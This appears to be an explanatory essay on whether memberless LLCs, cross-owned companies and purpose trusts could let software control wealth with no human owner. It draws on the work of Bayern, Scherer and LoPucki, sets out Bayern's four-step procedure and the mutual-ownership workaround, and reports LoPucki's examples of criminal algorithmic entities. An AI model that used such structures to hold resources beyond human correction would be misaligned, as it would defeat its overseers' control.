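# Memberless companies and purpose trusts as vehicles for AI-controlled wealth

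## How the law ties property to people

An ownerless vehicle is a company or trust whose assets and profits no human has a claim to. In 2014 Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, proposed that someone could set up such a company under existing American law, put software in charge of it and then leave the company. A program cannot own a bank account, but under Bayern's proposal it would hardly need to, because the company would own the account and the program's output would determine how the company spent the money.

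*Company Law and Autonomous Systems* (Bayern, Burri and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of an online storage service run entirely by software. Customers pay through an automated interface, perhaps in cryptocurrency. The software uses the money to rent storage from suppliers such as Amazon or Oracle, and it sends customers their files on request. The contracts with customers promise only what the algorithms can deliver. The paper leaves aside who would profit. Suppose nobody does, and the service keeps whatever fees remain after it pays for its servers. With a surplus of $100,000 a year, it would hold $1 million after ten years, before interest, and no human would have an owner's claim to any of it.

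### Legal persons

A legal person is anything the law allows to own property, make contracts, sue and be sued. Human beings are natural persons. Companies and other bodies with the same basic abilities are juridical persons, which some writers call juristic persons. *The Rights Monster* (Hoel and Aguirre 2026), a paper that opposes personhood for AI, notes that tradition credits the idea of juridical persons to Pope Innocent IV, whose 1250 commentary on church law explained how a monastery could have rights although it had no soul.

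The business partnership shows what legal personality adds. Bayern's *Business Law Beyond Business* recounts that a partnership under the older common law was only a relationship between people, much like a friendship. It could not own a warehouse or sign a lease. The partners held the property for one another, and when a customer failed to pay, they had to sue in their own names. Partnerships began to act legally in the partnership's name only in the twentieth century.

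The Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, describes legal personality in the discussion paper *AI and the Law* (2025) as a bundle of rights and obligations. The bundle can differ between kinds of person, so a company can own land but cannot marry. Temples in India and a river in New Zealand also have a form of legal personality, but they are exceptions. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) points out that the usual juridical persons, such as corporations, churches and governments, are all groupings of human beings.

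Software has no such status. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a panel of judges and lawyers, published a statement on liability for AI harms in July 2026. According to the law firm Freshfields, its reasoning starts from the premise that AI systems have no legal personality and cannot themselves be liable. The nearest American ruling is the D.C. Circuit's *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), a copyright case in which the computer scientist Stephen Thaler had named a program as the sole author of a picture. A copyright is property that belongs to the author from the moment of creation, and the judges observed that "machines do not have property". They treated this as one of several clues to what Congress meant by "author", so the ruling offers little guidance on companies. They also cautioned that copyright protected books by married women in the nineteenth century, although the law then barred those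 women from owning copyrights. The legal rules on who can own things change, and some legislatures are already trying to fix them in place. AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* reports that four American states have banned legal personhood for AI.

In *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, Bayern (2019) accepts that a robot cannot buy real estate and supposes that a hundred lawyers would probably all agree. Bayern's proposal requires no change in the legal status of software, because the storage company would be the legal person and the program would only direct it.

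### Title, control and benefit

Someone who owns a house outright has title, control and benefit, which usually go together. Title means that the house is legally theirs and that they are the one who can transfer it. Control means that they decide who lives there and whether to knock down a wall. Benefit means that they receive the rent and the sale price.

Business law has long separated title, control and benefit. A traditional corporation holds title to its factory, its board of directors controls what happens there, and its shareholders benefit in proportion to their shares. Someone with 20% of the common shares has a right to 20% of the dividends and of whatever is left when the corporation dissolves, but has no right to take a machine from the factory.

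In the ownerless storage service, the company would have title to the property and the software would control it, but nobody would have the benefit of ownership. Customers would get the storage they paid for, but a contract for file storage gives them no share in the surplus.

### The limited liability company

Bayern's argument mainly concerns one American business form, the limited liability company (LLC). An LLC's owners are called members, and it needs only one. The members can run the business themselves, as partners would (a member-managed LLC), or leave that to managers (a manager-managed LLC). Limited liability protects the members' own savings. If the storage service lost its customers' files and a court awarded damages larger than the company's assets, the customers could not normally collect the difference from the members.

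The Law Commission notes that limited liability has a reputation as a "privilege". In return for it, English law requires a company to register, name its directors and the people with significant control over it, and file accounts every year. American LLC law requires less. Under the Revised Uniform Limited Liability Company Act, a model statute that several states have adopted in some version, the founding document filed with the state only has to give basic facts such as the company's name, its address and an agent who accepts legal papers for it.

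An LLC's operating agreement sets out who decides what. It is a private contract that outsiders generally cannot see. Delaware's statute states a policy of giving "maximum effect" to freedom of contract in such agreements. According to a 2019 post on the law blog of the University of Oxford Faculty of Law, an LLC can have a single person in charge, or it can copy the structure of the United States government, with a two-chamber board, an executive and a separate group of adjudicators for internal disputes.

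This freedom allows the agreement to provide that the company will do whatever a particular program's output indicates, as long as a court could verify the output. The program need not be intelligent. Bayern remarks that, by the same reasoning, a dog could control an LLC if the agreement listed conditions that the dog could trigger. A company that fails to answer a lawsuit loses by default, so a founder who wanted the company to be fully independent would need to plan for lawsuits. The founder could keep a lawyer on retainer whose only power was to defend the company.

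None of this is very radical as long as an ordinary member remains, because a sole member can normally rewrite the operating agreement at any time, switch off the software and take the gains. The disputed step is the last, in which that member leaves and the company continues as a zero-member LLC.

### Trusts and charities

A trust separates benefit from title without necessarily creating a new legal person. The settlor gives property to a trustee, who must hold it for a beneficiary. For example, a grandmother might transfer $200,000 to a bank to pay for her grandson's education. The bank has title to the money and decides how to invest it, but must use it for the grandson. If the bank spends it on something else, he can go to court. A trust depends heavily on someone like the grandson, who has a reason to complain and the legal standing to do so. A purpose trust serves an aim and has no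 beneficiary, so someone else has to fill that role.

Software cannot be a trustee because a trustee has to hold title. A company can be one, so software might still fill the role indirectly by directing the company.

A charity can be a company or a trust, but it must serve a public purpose, such as education or the relief of poverty, and nobody may draw its profits as an owner. Because the public at large cannot easily sue, a public official, usually the state attorney general in the United States, does some of what a beneficiary does in a private trust. An ordinary LLC needs no public purpose and has no such official overseeing how it uses its money.

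Swiss foundations already hold property that no one owns as a member or shareholder. Bayern and colleagues describe such a foundation as an estate that a settlor dedicates to a purpose, and by definition it has no members. It may run a business, though it must not seek profit for its own sake. Swiss law still puts people in charge of this property. The government requires a board of at least three trustees, all of them human, and a public authority permanently supervises the foundation, with some exceptions. A few German scholars object to companies without members because a founder could use one to get around the law of foundations.

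### What an owner does

If the storage service still had a human member, that person would see profits fall when the software started paying too much for servers. The member could then replace the software or bring in a human manager. If that failed, the member could sell the company to a competitor, or close it, pay the creditors and keep what was left. In a good year, the member could take out the profit and spend it or invest it elsewhere.

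Without a member, nobody has the power to stop a program that overpays, sell the company or withdraw its surplus, unless the founder wrote a rule for it into the operating agreement. Bayern and colleagues worry about this rigidity, because founders are bad at setting an organisation's aims for all time and their instructions may be impossible to revise once they have gone. They also suspect that real influence would pass to whichever programmer the company hired to repair its software, even though that person would have no formal role in its decisions.

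Outsiders would still have some power over the company. Creditors could sue it, regulators could forbid what it does, and a state could bring proceedings to dissolve it, as Bayern acknowledges. But creditors would have no grounds to sue a storage service that paid its suppliers on time, even as it grew richer.

### Three questions, and few rulings

Three questions then matter for the storage service and its growing bank balance. The first is whether such a vehicle can exist, either as a zero-member LLC or as a purpose trust. If it can, the others are whether anyone can make it follow the founder's instructions or the general law, and whether it must ever pay anything out.

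The last question arises because some ownerless wealth already comes with that duty. American private foundations, charities that usually have a single donor, must spend or give away a minimum amount each year in proportion to their assets. The storage service has no charitable aim, so it is far from clear that any such payout rule would apply to it. Bayern and colleagues give a second example that is a closer case. A rich founder, taking the Internet Archive as a model but not trusting people to carry on the work, commits money to software meant to preserve digital records forever.

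Nearly everything written on these questions is legal argument, in which scholars predict how judges would interpret statutes. No court appears to have ruled on a company or trust that has no owner and takes its instructions from software. Bayern's 2019 essay defends one set of predictions. In 2017, Bayern and colleagues knew of no litigation over the British version of the scheme, which uses a limited liability partnership. Even on the more ordinary question of who is liable when AI causes harm, few cases had reached the courts by July 2026, according to *The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026), a notice from the London barristers' chambers 4 Pump Court.

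Someone may already have tried to run a company without members, even though no court has ruled on whether that is allowed. An operating agreement is a private document, so an outsider would have to discover that a company had no members, and prove it, before a judge could rule.

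## What LLC statutes say about a company with no members

In 1986 the legal scholar Meir Dan-Cohen imagined a corporation that comes to own itself by buying back all of its shares, leaving it with no shareholders. Bayern (2014) took up the idea in *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC* after noticing that Bitcoin lets a program receive and spend money without a bank. Bayern asked how a responsible programmer might fit such a program into existing law, and proposed an LLC with no members.

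The argument about LLC statutes takes up only a few paragraphs of the 2014 essay. In 2015, Bayern turned it into a procedure in a paper whose second version appeared as *The Implications of Modern Business-Entity Law for the Regulation of Autonomous Systems* (2016).

### The four steps

To follow this procedure, the founder of the online storage service would first form an LLC and become its only member. In Delaware this takes a short certificate, which does not have to name the owner under the Delaware Code's *§ 18-201. Certificate of formation*. This gives the program nothing yet, but the LLC is a legal person that can open a bank account and sign a contract with Amazon.

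Next, the founder adopts an operating agreement under which the company will do whatever the program's output indicates. Bayern defends this step by arguing that agreements are "isomorphic" with algorithms, meaning that a contract can give legal effect to any state of a program that people can observe. Ordinary contracts already do something similar, as when a lease ties the rent to a published price index. Under the model LLC statute, the Uniform Law Commission's *Uniform Limited Liability Company Act* (2014), the operating agreement governs "the activities and affairs of the company", which seems broad enough to cover buying server space.

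If the program now orders 50 terabytes of storage at $1,000 a month, the company has probably made a contract. Bayern notes that modern law tends to treat a program like any other tool for communicating an offer. The program can in effect commit the company's money, but only while the founder, as sole member, allows it. The law professor Lauren Scholz has argued that contracts that defer to algorithms may be too indefinite to enforce. Bayern replies that the founder can make this one as definite as necessary.

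The founder then transfers the equipment, the money and the software rights to the company. The program's output can now direct real assets. The software rights matter as much as the money because a founder who kept the copyright might later withdraw permission to use the code and stop the service.

Finally, the founder withdraws and the company has no members. The withdrawal gives the program no new powers, but it leaves nobody with a member's power to rewrite the operating agreement or replace the program, so an arrangement the founder could have cancelled becomes permanent. It lasts only if the founder has already put a clause in the agreement under which the company continues without members.

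Under the uniform act, a member can withdraw at any time, but by default a voluntary withdrawal is wrongful if it happens before the company has finished winding up. The member must then compensate the company for any damage the withdrawal causes. A founder who did not change this default could in theory face a claim from the company that the program now directs.

A bigger problem is that, as the Uniform Law Commission explains, a member who withdraws loses their vote but by default keeps the right to receive distributions, as a "transferee" with only an economic interest. If the storage company later paid out its $1 million, the founder would receive it. A zero-member LLC is therefore not automatically ownerless. The founder would also have to cancel the economic interest, which the act appears to allow if the operating agreement provides for it, or transfer it to something other than a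 human being. None of Bayern's four steps deals with this interest.

Leaving the company also does not free the founder from liability for past mistakes. Bayern points out that limited liability does not protect people from the consequences of their own negligence. If careless code destroyed customers' files, the customers might still be able to sue the founder who wrote it.

### When the last member leaves

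LLC statutes address companies with no members because a company can lose all its members by accident. Bayern gives the example of an LLC that holds a family's assets. When the second parent dies, the agreement gives the children thirty days to decide whether to become members, and the company may have none during that time. If the law closed the company on the day of the death, the family might have to sell assets it wanted to keep, so statutes allow time to bring in a new member. Bayern's construction depends on keeping the company without members permanently.

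The uniform act gives the founder the most help. Its 2006 version, which Bayern relied on in 2014, dissolved an LLC after "90 consecutive days during which the company has no members". Amendments in 2013 kept the 90-day period but let transferees with rights to a majority of distributions prevent dissolution by agreeing to admit a new member before it ends. In the storage company, the founder would hold those rights by default.

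Most of the act consists of default rules, which apply only if the operating agreement does not replace them. A separate list sets out what an agreement cannot change. For example, it cannot remove the company's capacity to be sued, or its duty to pay its debts and distribute its assets after it dissolves. It also cannot alter the grounds on which a court may dissolve the company at a member's request, or the state's power to dissolve it administratively.

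The 90-day rule is not on the list. In 2014 Bayern conceded that this might be an oversight. The official comments make that less likely, because the Uniform Law Commission describes all the causes of dissolution there as default rules, except court-ordered and administrative dissolution, and adds that agreements commonly vary them. An agreement could therefore replace 90 days with 90 years, or apparently with no limit. Still, the drafters may have been thinking of families who need a longer deadline, and they give no example of a company that stays memberless forever.

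If the founder of the storage company withdraws on 1 January without having written a continuation clause, and nobody admits a new member, the company has to start closing down at the end of March. By then it will have added about $25,000 to its bank balance. With the clause, on Bayern's reading of the act, the company can keep operating after March and accumulating money towards its first $1 million.

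Delaware's rule is less helpful to the founder. Under the Delaware Code's *§ 18-801. Dissolution*, an LLC dissolves when it has no members, unless it is continued within 90 days or another period set by the agreement. The last member's personal representative, such as an executor, can agree to continue the company and to become a member or nominate someone else. Or a new member can join under a clause written specifically for this situation. In both cases the new membership takes effect from the moment the last member left, so the company is treated as never having been without a member.

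The agreement can lengthen the period, and can even oblige the personal representative to step in, but both exceptions ultimately require a new member. A founder might try setting the period at 500 years. The statute sets no maximum, so the company's lawyer could argue that the company survives while the period runs. An opponent could reply that the company dissolved when the founder left, and that only admitting a new member can reverse this. The opponent's reading seems closer to the text, and even under the company's reading, a new member must join by the end of the 500 years. The exception for personal representatives also suits a death better than a planned exit, since a healthy founder who leaves normally has no executor.

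New York's rule, in the New York State Senate's *§ 701. Dissolution* (2014), has the same basic structure but a default period of 180 days. The last member's legal representative must agree in writing to continue the company, and either the representative or an assignee must become a member. The agreement can substitute "such other period" for the 180 days, which Bayern and colleagues read as letting the company remain memberless for as long as the agreement specifies.

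That reading relies heavily on a few words. The "other period" is a deadline for the representative to agree, and the statute does not describe it as a time when the company may do without members. The section's phrase "unless otherwise provided in the operating agreement" qualifies the exception for a rescue, not the main rule that a company with no members dissolves. An agreement can clearly change the terms of a rescue or rule one out, but it is doubtful that it can make a rescue unnecessary.

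| Statute | Time allowed for a new member | Who can bring one in | Can the operating agreement override the rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform act, with 2013 amendments | 90 days | Transferees with rights to a majority of distributions | Yes, according to the official comments |
| Delaware | 90 days, or the period in the agreement | The last member's personal representative, or anyone whom a specific clause in the agreement empowers | It can change the period and the method, but probably cannot dispense with a new member |
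| New York | 180 days, or the period in the agreement | The last member's legal representative, in writing | It can change the period or rule out a rescue, but probably cannot dispense with a new member |

Some states may be more permissive. According to Bayern, Virginia allows people to form an LLC with no members, and its statute sets no default time limit for replacing the last member. North Carolina has dropped its requirement that an LLC have at least one initial member. The 2006 uniform act also allowed companies to start without members. People can use such provisions to form a "shelf LLC" in advance and keep it until they need it. The provisions are good evidence that a legislature can accept a memberless company for a while, but weaker evidence that it wanted to let one run a business indefinitely.

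The founder needs only one state with a favourable statute. The law of the state where an LLC is formed governs its internal affairs, and other states generally respect this. A New Yorker could therefore form the storage company elsewhere to avoid New York's dissolution rule. But the founder would have to read the chosen state's statute, because a legislature can change the uniform act when adopting it.

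Even if the continuation clause failed, the company would not disappear at once. Bayern observes that a dissolved LLC remains a legal person while it winds up, and suggests that an algorithm could control it during that time. The Uniform Law Commission notes that winding up has no fixed deadline and that courts have sometimes let it last for years. One Ohio court held that a dissolved partnership could keep operating under a valuable lease until the lease expired. If the storage company had sold five-year contracts, it might similarly argue that it could keep operating until they expired.

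But the company would exist only to settle its affairs, and people could step in to do that. Under the uniform act, the last member's legal representative may take over, and if that person fails to act, the transferees can appoint someone. The New York State Senate's *§ 703. Winding up* lets a court take charge if a member's legal representative or assignee applies and shows cause. The Delaware Code lets the last member's personal representative revive a dissolved company before its final cancellation, but the revived company must again have a member.

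### Two companies that own each other

A founder who does not want to rely on a continuation clause can use cross-ownership instead. In Bayern's version, the founder forms two LLCs, A and B, and gives each an operating agreement that defers to the program. The founder then makes B a member of A and A a member of B, and withdraws from both.

For the storage service, A might run the business while B holds the savings. After the founder leaves, A and B are each other's only member. The 90-day period in the uniform act and the periods in Delaware and New York begin only when a company has no members, so none of them starts.

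Neither member seems to need to be human. The Delaware Code's *§ 18-301. Admission of members* provides for admitting a "person", a word that in business law usually includes companies. Bayern notes that companies have been members and managers of other companies for decades. Based on the statutes' wording alone, cross-ownership is the safer of the two routes, especially in Delaware and New York.

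American corporation law is more restrictive. In Delaware, a corporation's majority-owned subsidiary cannot vote the shares it holds in its parent, because the parent's directors could use those votes to keep themselves in office. Bayern finds no equivalent ban in the typical LLC statute. A and B might never need to vote in any case, since their operating agreements already leave decisions to the program.

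The founder must again deal with the economic interests, because by default a departing member keeps the right to distributions from both companies. Suppose the founder assigns the interest in A to B, and the interest in B to A. If A then distributes its surplus of $100,000, B receives it and can distribute it back to A the following year. The two companies can repeat this indefinitely without any human receiving the money as an owner.

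Cross-ownership may also give the program a power it would lack in a zero-member LLC. Under the uniform act's default rules, the members of an LLC can amend its operating agreement by unanimous consent. A's only member is B, which acts as the program's output directs, so the program could in effect change the rules of the company it runs. This would help if the founder's instructions became outdated, but it would also let the program remove any limits the founder had set. To prevent that, the founder could require an outsider's consent to every amendment, which according to Bayern the uniform act expressly permits.

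Each company's survival also depends on the other's. By default under the uniform act, a member of a member-managed LLC ceases to be a member if it goes bankrupt, and a company ceases to be a member of any LLC when it no longer exists. If B went bankrupt, A would lose its only member and the 90 days would begin. A larger group would be sturdier. If three companies each had the other two as members and one failed, the others would each still have a member.

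Bayern also describes a way to have human members with no power. The founder pays 1,000 scattered strangers a small sum each to become members, under an agreement that requires 990 of them to approve any new business decision or amendment. Twenty of them promise in advance to vote against everything. That leaves at most 980 votes in favour, so no decision or amendment can pass unless at least ten of the twenty break their promise. Because the company has members, the rules on memberless companies do not apply. It would be ownerless only if the strangers also had no right to its money.

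### English, German and Swiss law

In 2017 Bayern and colleagues looked for similar possibilities in three European legal systems and concluded that none was as flexible as the American LLC.

An ordinary English company must have at least one human director, so software cannot be solely in charge. The limited liability partnership (LLP) is more promising because its members decide how it works by private agreement. It needs two members, but both can be companies. In the safer version of the scheme, two companies remain as members and agree that the LLP will act on the software's output.

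In the riskier version, both members leave at the same moment. A member who knowingly carries on alone for more than six months can become personally liable for the LLP's debts, but if both leave together, nobody is left to be liable. No rule automatically closes the LLP, but Bayern and colleagues doubt that it would be stable. A creditor could ask a court to wind it up even if it had plenty of money. The LLP also could not file valid accounts, because a member must authenticate them. The registrar could therefore eventually strike off even a storage service with $1 million in the bank, ending its legal existence.

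The German equivalent of an LLC is the GmbH. Lawyers have argued about the *Kein-Mann-GmbH*, or "no-man company", since Max Hachenburg published an article on it in 1915. A GmbH can lose its last member if it acquires all of its own shares, for example by inheriting them from its sole owner. Hachenburg thought such a company could continue indefinitely, while some later scholars have argued that any transaction that would create one is void. Most scholars now accept that a GmbH can exist without members temporarily, on the way to dissolution, but they disagree about whether dissolution begins automatically.

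One of the main objections to the no-man company is that nobody can make its decisions, and Bayern and colleagues think software could weaken that objection by making them. But German law also requires a GmbH's directors to be human, so the software could not formally direct the company even if the company survived without members. They conclude that a human member would have to stay on as a chaperone.

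Swiss law rules out both American routes more clearly. A Swiss corporation cannot own all of its own shares, either directly or through a subsidiary, so cross-ownership fails too. Swiss corporations and LLCs also need at least one human director. That director could let a program run the business, but the courts might treat the program's decisions as the director's own if something went wrong. A shareholder could promise to cover the director's losses, but the company would need to have a shareholder.

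A Swiss foundation avoids the membership problem because it has human trustees and no members, but its purpose matters more than an American LLC's does. Bayern and colleagues think a foundation would qualify if it ran a storage service for its users or a digital archive for the public. A foundation that ran a program purely for the program's own sake might not, because it would have no beneficiaries.

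A founder could instead form an LLC in the United States and do business in Europe, but it is unclear whether European countries would accept this arrangement. They recognise many foreign companies, but Bayern and colleagues suggest that this tolerance depends on some familiarity with what the companies are for.

### From wording to rulings

A close reading of a statute can show which arguments a founder's lawyer could make, but not whether a judge would accept them. Judges have sometimes allowed more than people thought a statute permitted. Bayern and colleagues cite *Salomon v. Salomon*, the 1897 case in which the English courts recognised a company with effectively one owner as a separate legal person, although many had believed that the Companies Act was never intended to cover such businesses. An American judge could take an equally practical view of a memberless storage service, or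 could decide that legislators assumed an LLC would have members and saw no need to require them.

Experts also disagree about what the same words mean. The uniform partnership act defines a partnership as an association of "two or more persons", but other parts of the act describe how one of two partners can leave. Bayern points to a published debate between two leading scholars of partnership law, Robert Hillman and Donald Weidner, over whether the business can continue as a partnership with only one partner left. A judge would face a similar problem with an LLC whose only member had gone.

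## Would courts accept it? The dispute among legal scholars

The lawyer Matthew Scherer has made the most detailed argument that American judges would not accept Bayern's memberless company, first in three blog posts in 2017 and then in a law review article. Bayern wrote the 2019 essay largely as a reply to Scherer, whom he quotes throughout.

Bayern and Scherer disagree about less than their long exchange suggests. Scherer (2018), in *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues*, mainly objects to the last step, in which the founder of the storage company leaves and nobody takes their place. Scherer seems to agree with Bayern about two companies that own each other. In one of the 2017 posts that Bayern quotes, Scherer could find no provision "that would obviously prevent or even discourage such a setup".

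### What legislators meant

According to Bayern, Scherer accepts that a memberless company might fit the literal words of some LLC statutes. But he thinks it would defeat their intent, so courts would stop it as they stop other technical abuses. Judges sometimes do this in tax cases, where a transaction can comply with the wording of the tax code and still fail because its only purpose is to avoid tax.

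Scherer's evidence includes the pronouns in New York's LLC statute, which refers to a manager as "him or her". Scherer calls this a "legislative Freudian slip" that shows legislators wanted human beings in ultimate control. Bayern convincingly answers that companies have managed other companies in New York for decades, and that legislators often use such pronouns loosely. A Florida banking law, for example, protects a creditor's right to have "his or her debts" paid, although many creditors are companies.

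Bayern also argues that the drafters of modern LLC statutes knew that companies could be memberless. Carter Bishop, a co-reporter (one of the lead drafters) of the 2006 uniform act, recalled that the shelf LLC "attracted considerable debate" before the drafters included a version of it. In Minnesota, the default 90-day limit on having no members starts only after the first member has joined, so a new company can apparently remain without members indefinitely.

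Courts and legislatures have also accepted business structures that earlier lawmakers did not plan for. In 1938 the legal scholar Warner Fuller wrote that it would be hard to find authority for a one-person corporation in American incorporation statutes taken at face value. In 1953 another scholar, Bernard Cataldo, reported that judges had generally approved such corporations. More recently, Vermont created a type of LLC whose governance can run "in whole or in part" on blockchain technology, the shared digital ledgers behind cryptocurrencies.

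These examples weaken Scherer's objection but do not refute it. A one-person corporation still has an owner, and the Vermont provision that Bayern quotes concerns how a company makes decisions, not whether anyone owns it. Even writers who share Bayern's view of the statutes accept part of Scherer's premise. Gervais and Nay (2023) favour giving AI a legal form in their *Science* essay, *Artificial Intelligence and Interspecific Law*, but in an article for the *Atlanta Journal-Constitution* they concede that legislators "probably weren't thinking of AI" when they wrote the LLC laws.

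Statutes often permit things that legislators did not foresee, so a judge would probably ask whether a permanent vacancy conflicts with something the legislators wanted. If they allowed 90 days so that a dead member's family could find a replacement, a company that never looks for one is using the rule for the opposite purpose. This argument would be strongest under the stricter statutes of Delaware and New York.

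### Whether an LLC must have a member

Scherer also argues that an LLC must have a member by definition. New York's statute defines an LLC as "an unincorporated organization of one or more persons", and Scherer concludes that "an LLC ceases to be an LLC once it becomes memberless". On this view, the storage company would stop being an LLC when its founder left, whatever its operating agreement provided.

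Bayern replies that New York's definition applies only "unless the context otherwise requires". The same statute's 180-day rescue period would make little sense if the company had already stopped being an LLC. Since 1953 the Uniform Law Commission has told its drafters to keep substantive rules out of definitions, and an American court held in 1993 that definitions are not operative provisions.

Scherer reads the uniform act as requiring either members or managers to run every LLC, which would rule out a company directed only by software. But the act defines a member-managed LLC as one that is not manager-managed, so the two categories cover every possible LLC. The storage company, with no members and no managers, would therefore count as member-managed, odd as that sounds.

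Bayern's replies refute the claim that the company would end at once, but they do not show that it could last forever. Bayern asks why a definition that tolerates a temporary absence of members should help decide how long the absence may last. One answer is that judges interpret an unclear clause in light of the rest of the statute. New York's phrase "such other period" is unclear, and the definition gives judges a reason to read it narrowly. The argument is weaker elsewhere because, according to Bayern, most LLC statutes do not define an LLC as something with members.

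Scherer also relies on a 1934 New York decision that described a corporation's dissolution as its "utter extinction". Bayern points out that New York's highest court reversed that decision a year later. The court held that a company whose right to exist is in dispute keeps enough "life" to defend that right. If someone claimed that the storage company had dissolved, the company could presumably pay a lawyer to argue that it had not.

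Cross-ownership largely avoids the problem of definition. In *Autonomous Systems as Legal Agents*, a student note from Duke Law School, Powell concludes that cross-ownership would work even in a state that requires every LLC to have a member.

Powell raises a different difficulty, which is that the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of the American law on acting for others, treats a computer program as incapable of being a principal or an agent. A court might see the storage company as a program rather than a true legal person, and so doubt that it could hire an agent to sign a lease. Powell thinks the company should still qualify, because the LLC has the rights and duties no matter what directs it, but acknowledges that the question is open.

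### Fear and human interests

Bayern suspects that the technical arguments stem from a simpler feeling that the idea is too strange or frightening for a court to tolerate. Scherer predicts that judges would call the result absurd, and cites a legal dictionary's description of law as something that orders "human activities and relations". Bayern would gladly give up a literal reading of a statute if it led to bad results. They therefore disagree about whether a memberless company does enough harm to justify a court's intervention, and whether anyone is in a position to ask for it.

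In *Autonomous Legal Entities are Already Possible Under American Law*, Bayern gives the example of a robot-controlled LLC that buys a house for $350,000. Eight months later, when the house is worth $390,000, the neighbours discover that a robot controls the LLC, and either they or the seller sue. The court would have to decide what wrong the plaintiffs had suffered and what it could do about it. Bayern asks whether the seller should recover her home and also keep the money just because the buyer offends her. Even if she returned the $350,000, she would gain the $40,000 increase in value. A storage service run by such an LLC would be harder still to unwind, since it might have completed millions of transactions before anyone objected.

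This is a good answer to the neighbours and the seller, but Bayern has chosen people with weak cases. Disapproval of the owner next door is not normally a legal claim, and the seller received the price she had agreed to. Suppose instead that the founder has died, and a daughter who inherited the founder's economic interest argues that the company dissolved when the founder left it. She wants the company to sell the house, pay its debts and give her what remains. Dissolution only starts the winding up, so a judge could agree with her without undoing the purchase or any other past transaction. The founder could weaken her claim by cancelling the economic interest before leaving.

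Bayern also doubts that courts could draw a sensible line between permitted and forbidden uses of software. Programs already accept online orders and apply pay rises without anyone approving each one. Four friends could remain as members of the storage company, require a unanimous vote to interfere with the program, and promise by contract not to do so. If that is lawful, banning the memberless version would achieve little.

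This shows that a founder could get around a ban, but not that judges would refuse to impose one. The difference between one member and none is easy to see, and LLC statutes already attach consequences to it. It also affects who can take the money, because the four friends could release one another from their promises and share out the company's $1 million, which nobody could do in a company with no members.

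Bayern answers the objection that organisations should exist for human purposes with the example of a memberless company that uses software to award grants to people who produce computer-verifiable mathematical proofs. The money goes to people, although none of them is a member. The example counters the claim that memberless companies can never serve people, but it does not answer the objection for the storage company, which gives its surplus to nobody.

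Bayern would have the law deal with abuse by targeting the harm and leaving the company's structure alone. *The New York Times* documented how ordinary LLCs obscured the ownership of expensive apartments, and nobody concluded that the LLC statutes were absurd. But Bayern sets aside whether software-run companies would make fraud too hard to police, which a judge worried about consequences would want answered. Fraud requires human intent, and if the storage service falsely told customers that it kept backups, a prosecutor might find nobody who had meant to deceive them.

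Bayern's last reply is weaker than his others. He argues that the idea can hardly be absurd when scholars have debated it for decades and the European Parliament has proposed a special legal status for robots. But the Parliament was asking for a new law, so its proposal is little evidence that it thought existing company law already provided such a status.

### LoPucki's warning

Lynn LoPucki, then a law professor at UCLA, agreed with Bayern about the law and found it alarming. In *Algorithmic Entities*, LoPucki (2018) uses the title phrase for companies and other legal entities that no human controls. A company gives the software that controls it an identity. People who would hesitate to deal with a program may readily sign a contract with an LLC, and they can't tell from its name what makes its decisions.

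LoPucki expects algorithmic entities to do best in crime, where they would have the greatest advantage over businesses that humans control. Courts cannot imprison a program, and fear of death or capture would not deter it. One example is a broker that matches hired killers with customers and launders its fees through layers of shell companies. LoPucki supports this prediction with reasoning and hypothetical businesses. A criminal program could collect cryptocurrency without forming a company, so it would need one mainly to deal with banks, landlords and ordinary suppliers.

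LoPucki's argument rests on four features of company law:

1. Algorithms can lawfully have exclusive control of most kinds of legal entity in most countries, as well as of American LLCs.
2. A company can quickly and easily change the law that governs it by moving.
3. Governments, particularly in the United States, cannot tell who controls the companies they register.
4. States compete for registrations, and since companies can move so easily, it is "virtually impossible" for any government to regulate control by algorithms.

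LoPucki's claim about most entities in most countries is doubtful. Bayern and colleagues found that English companies, German GmbHs and Swiss corporations all need at least one human director. According to Rhee's *Do AIs Dream of Electric Boards?* (2024), US law also requires the managers of corporations to be human. LoPucki's claim is easier to defend if it includes companies whose human director does whatever the program indicates, but that director could still refuse.

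The claim that governments do not know who controls companies is much stronger. People can form a Delaware LLC without naming its owner. Congress passed a disclosure law, but in March 2025 federal authorities announced that they would stop enforcing it against American companies, according to *Revamped New York LLC Transparency Law Clears Legislature*, a notice from the law firm BCLP.

### Competition for registrations

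American states compete for company registrations, which earn them money wherever the companies do business. In 1993 the Yale law professor Roberta Romano called this competition the "genius of American corporate law", because it gives states a reason to write laws that suit investors. LoPucki argues that most scholars tolerate the competition because they think it affects only a company's directors, officers and shareholders, who chose to take part. But these laws also determine who can control a company and what the public can find out about it. Because companies prefer not to be regulated and can choose their regulator, LoPucki expects a race to "no meaningful regulation at all".

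If Minnesota passed a law requiring every LLC to have a human member, the founder of the storage company could register it in another state, and an existing company could try to move before the law took effect. Some states have passed laws against legal personhood for AI. *The Personhood Predicament*, a podcast from the law firm Paul, Weiss, describes Idaho's law as one of several broad but clear prohibitions. But AI Frontiers points out that these laws do not address whether something that is not a person can run a corporation. They would probably not affect the storage company, because its legal person is the LLC.

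But competition among states has not removed every rule that keeps software from controlling a company. Delaware dominates the market for corporate registrations, yet its LLC statute is stricter on memberless companies than the uniform act. Corporations must still have human directors after decades of competition. LoPucki could answer that few customers have ever wanted a non-human director or a company with no owner, and that states might drop these rules if demand grew. That is possible, but his argument would then depend on a prediction about what states will do.

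Bayern wrote in 2015, in a passage that Powell quotes, that legislatures could "easily amend the LLC acts" to prevent algorithmic entities. A single state could do this, but it would achieve little unless every other state did the same. A federal rule requiring a human member would bind all fifty states at once. LoPucki notes that the federal government has allowed the competition among states to continue, which implies that the government could limit it. A founder could then try registering abroad, but the United States could refuse to recognise unfamiliar kinds of foreign company.

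LoPucki is therefore persuasive about a state acting alone, but "virtually impossible" overstates the difficulty for Congress, where the main obstacle to passing such a rule is political. Enforcing the rule would be harder because, as Bayern observes, a founder could give a false name for the member, and a government that does not check who controls companies would be unlikely to notice.

### Rights and conditions

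LoPucki also warns that an algorithmic entity would have a company's constitutional rights, including the rights to speak freely and spend money on political campaigns. Bayern leaves those rights aside and considers only basic abilities such as owning property and making contracts.

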